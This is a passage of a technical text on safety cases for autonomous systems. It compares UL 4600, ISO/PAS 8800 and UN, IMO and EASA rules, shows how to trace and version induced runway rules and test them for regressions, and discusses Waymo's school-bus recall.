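Two technical standards help define what a safety case should contain. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case and does not prescribe a technology. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, its scope is the safety-related properties that can support a claim that a vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. It deals mainly with machine learning and does not go into particular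 methods. *AI and Functional Safety* (Simkin, 2023) lists several related documents, including annexes on machine learning in other vehicle standards, so engineers seldom work from one standard alone.

| Text | Traffic rules | Safety argument | Data and traceability | Symbolic rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN regulation | Compliance within the operating conditions | Safety case required | Credible test tools, data recording, incident reports | No method prescribed |
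| UK Act and draft principles | Acceptably low risk of an infraction | Safety case through UN type approval | Human-driving data must be representative | No method prescribed |
| IMO code | Collision regulations still apply | Safety equivalent to a conventional ship | Risk assessment and documented operating limits | No method prescribed |
| EASA guidance and proposal | Existing aviation rules still apply | Learning assurance | Detailed records of data and training | Main scope is data-driven systems |
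| UL 4600 | Part of the case for safe behaviour | Safety case required | Evidence linked to each claim | No method prescribed |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Left to other texts | Properties that support a safety claim | Data treated as part of development | Main scope is machine learning |

The "no method prescribed" entries mean that a manufacturer may present either kind of rule, but also that no regulator gives credit for readability alone. The manufacturer has to use the rules' readability to produce evidence, such as a proof or a measured review.

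### One safety-case fragment, built twice

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that the runway rules in a taxiing system's action filter block every taxi command that would put an aircraft on a runway where another is landing. Part of the case for this claim depends on whether the rules were hand-written or learned from data. In either case, the engineer must show that detectors supply correct predicates, that the filter checks every command, and that a fallback exists for an aircraft already on the runway.

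| Part | Hand-written rules | Induced rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The rules cover every such command, given correct predicates | The same |
| Argument | Experts derived the rules from aviation law and a hazard analysis, and other experts checked them | The rules separate reported incursions from routine traffic, work at airports left out of training, and agree with the law |
| Evidence | Legal text, derivation, review results, proofs, tests on incidents the authors had not seen | Reports and scenes, rejected data, learning records, tests at the other airports, proofs, named approval |
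| Weakest link | A situation nobody thought of, such as one runway recorded under two numbers | A hazard with no accepted report, or one whose rule the support check deleted |

The evidence for a single clause can be very similar whether the clause was hand-written or learned. Once a reviewer has compared a learned clause with the law and proved what it implies, its origin matters little to whether it is right. Origin still matters to the claim that the rules cover every incursion. An expert can support that claim with a systematic list of ways to enter a runway. For learned rules, the only support is examples, and the published rules caught 39 of 44 incursions, which is not enough to support the claim.

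Tracing the hand-written rule to the law also shows where the two differ. Under Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, a taxiing aircraft must stop at every runway holding position unless the control tower authorises it to continue. The runway clause allows an aircraft to cross an empty runway without authorisation, which Annex 2 forbids. The clause also blocks a crossing that a controller has authorised by mistake, which Annex 2 does not. The engineer therefore needs a second rule about clearances and should record the runway clause as a safety measure that goes beyond the legal text, because citing Annex 2 beside it without explanation would wrongly suggest that the two match.

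### Tracing a rule to its source

The record for a hand-written rule should identify the legal text and its date, the rule's author, the plain-language restatement that lawyers reviewed, and the reason for each number the law does not specify. For example, an auditor who asks why the assumed reaction time is 0.5 seconds should find the study or decision behind it and the name of the person responsible.

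An induced rule needs a longer record. The entries below are invented:

```
rule:        RWY-07, version 3
clause:      collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).
examples:    covers reports 12, 40 and 77; does not cover any routine scene
rejected:    reports 19 and 203 (no separating rule found)
extraction:  prompt version 4, model and date, saved output
vocabulary:  version 2, with the definition of landing_runway
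solver:      Popper version, 3 variables at most, time limit, random seed
approval:    name, date, legal text compared, objections
```

The saved output matters more than the prompt because a company may withdraw the language model that read the reports, and even the same model can return different predicates on another attempt. With the saved predicates, an auditor can repeat the learning step without the model. The solver entry needs to include the time limit because a search that stops after an hour may get further on a faster computer and return another rule. The random seed records the order in which the program tried the examples, and that order can affect which examples it rejects.

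The engineer should be able to follow these links in both directions. If investigators correct report 40, a search of the records will find every rule that depended on it. If a court reinterprets a regulation, the same search will find the hand-written rules derived from it and the induced rules whose approvers relied on it. The UN drafters have considered the general problem, and GlobalAutoRegs lists a Canadian paper from November 2025 on verifying the traceability of safety claims.

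### Changing an approved rule

Some changes affect only the facts that a rule uses. Runway numbers indicate compass directions, so airports renumber their runways as the magnetic north pole moves. The runway clause stays the same, but an outdated airport map would give it the wrong names. A new definition of `landing_runway` can also change what the filter blocks, even if the clause is unchanged. Rules, vocabulary, maps and detector software therefore need a shared version number, and an engineer who reverts one of them to an older version has to check that it still works with the rest.

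When the law changes, it is often better to write the new requirement by hand than to relabel the examples used to induce a rule and rely on the learner to infer it. Few incidents will have happened under the new law, so the learner would have little to generalise from.

After a new incident, engineers should find the cause before changing any rule. They can replay the incident with human-labelled predicates to check whether the detectors were at fault, in which case relearning the rules would not help. If the rules were at fault, the engineers can write a clause themselves or add the incident to the examples and run the learner again.

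Relearning can damage rules that a regulator has already approved. Suppose a new incident involves an aircraft crossing runway 13R while another lands on 31L, the opposite end of the same runway. The learner replaces the approved clause with a broader-looking one:

```
old:  collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2).
new:  collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,R1), same_runway(R1,R2), cross_runway(V0,R2).
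```

The new clause handles the incident. But if the airport map lists 13R and 31L as the same runway and omits that 13R is the same runway as itself, the closed-world assumption makes the omitted statement false. The new clause then misses the ordinary case that the old one caught.

| Landing recorded on | Crossing recorded on | Old clause | New clause with the incomplete map |
|---|---|---|---|
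| 13R | 31L | Missed | Caught |
| 13R | 13R | Caught | Missed |
| 13R | 22L | No alarm | No alarm |

An overall score can hide cases that the old rule set caught and the new one misses. If the old set catches 39 of 44 test incursions and the new one catches 41, the new set may have gained four and lost two. Regression tests, which rerun old cases after a change, should therefore compare the rule sets case by case. Every lost case needs an explanation before release, regardless of the overall score.

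A solver can make the comparison more general by looking for a situation in which

```
old rules raise an alarm  and  new rules do not
```

If no situation meets both conditions, the new rules catch everything the old ones caught, including cases nobody has tested. If the solver finds such a situation, the engineer can show it to the reviewer as an example. In the runway example, the solver would return an aircraft landing on 13R and another crossing 13R, if the engineer gives it the same incomplete map the vehicle uses.

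The safest way to extend an induced rule set is to keep the approved clauses unchanged and give the learner only the incidents they miss, along with all the routine scenes. If the rules contain no "not", an added clause can add alarms but cannot remove any. The additions may still cause false alarms, and after several years the set may contain overlapping clauses that are hard to review together. An engineer could then simplify the set and use a solver to check that its alarms have not changed.

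Each release may also need a regulator's approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) records that the UN working party on automated vehicles considered a new version of AI-based software relevant to an approval to be itself subject to approval. Under that view, a system that relearned its rules every night would be impractical. The engineer can still run the learner whenever new incidents arrive, provided its output remains a proposal until a person has reviewed it and the company has completed the approval steps.

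### Waymo and the stopped school buses

A recall by Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, shows that outsiders may learn little about a broken rule. US states require drivers to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped near such a bus and then drove around it. NHTSA opened an investigation in October after seeing a news report. Waymo said the bus had partly blocked the driveway the car was leaving, and from there the car could not see the bus's lights or stop sign.

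The school district in Austin, Texas, also counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars that autumn, and reported that some happened after Waymo had updated its software to address the problem. Waymo completed another update in November, and in December it filed a recall with NHTSA covering 3,067 vehicles. Austin reported more illegal passes after that, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026.

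These events involved a fleet with a low rate of serious crashes. The Department for Transport cites peer-reviewed research by Waymo, which found that its vehicles had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. A fleet can have this record and still pass stopped buses illegally, because doing so rarely ends in a crash. A safety case that relied on crash statistics alone would miss the violation, so a traffic rule needs its own test and monitor if breaking it can have severe consequences.

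Nineteen violations also do not give a violation rate. Calculating one requires the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered, and 19 violations in 200 encounters would be a very different problem from 19 in 20,000. Consumer Reports asks regulators to collect miles driven along with crash counts, but for this rule the number of encounters is more useful than miles driven.

It is unclear from the public accounts of the recall whether Waymo's software contained an explicit school-bus rule, a learned response or a mixture. Several faults would look the same to an observer. The cars may have failed to detect the stop arm, as Waymo's account of Atlanta suggests. The software may have treated the bus like a stop sign, where a driver is allowed to continue after stopping. Or the planner may have given other considerations more weight than a correct rule.

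A car that fails to detect the stop arm needs better detection, while one that treats proceeding after a stop as allowed needs a stricter rule. To tell these faults apart, an investigator would need the predicates and rule results that the car logged as it approached the bus. If the car logged "stop arm extended" as true and still drove on, the fault lies in the rule or in how it was attached.
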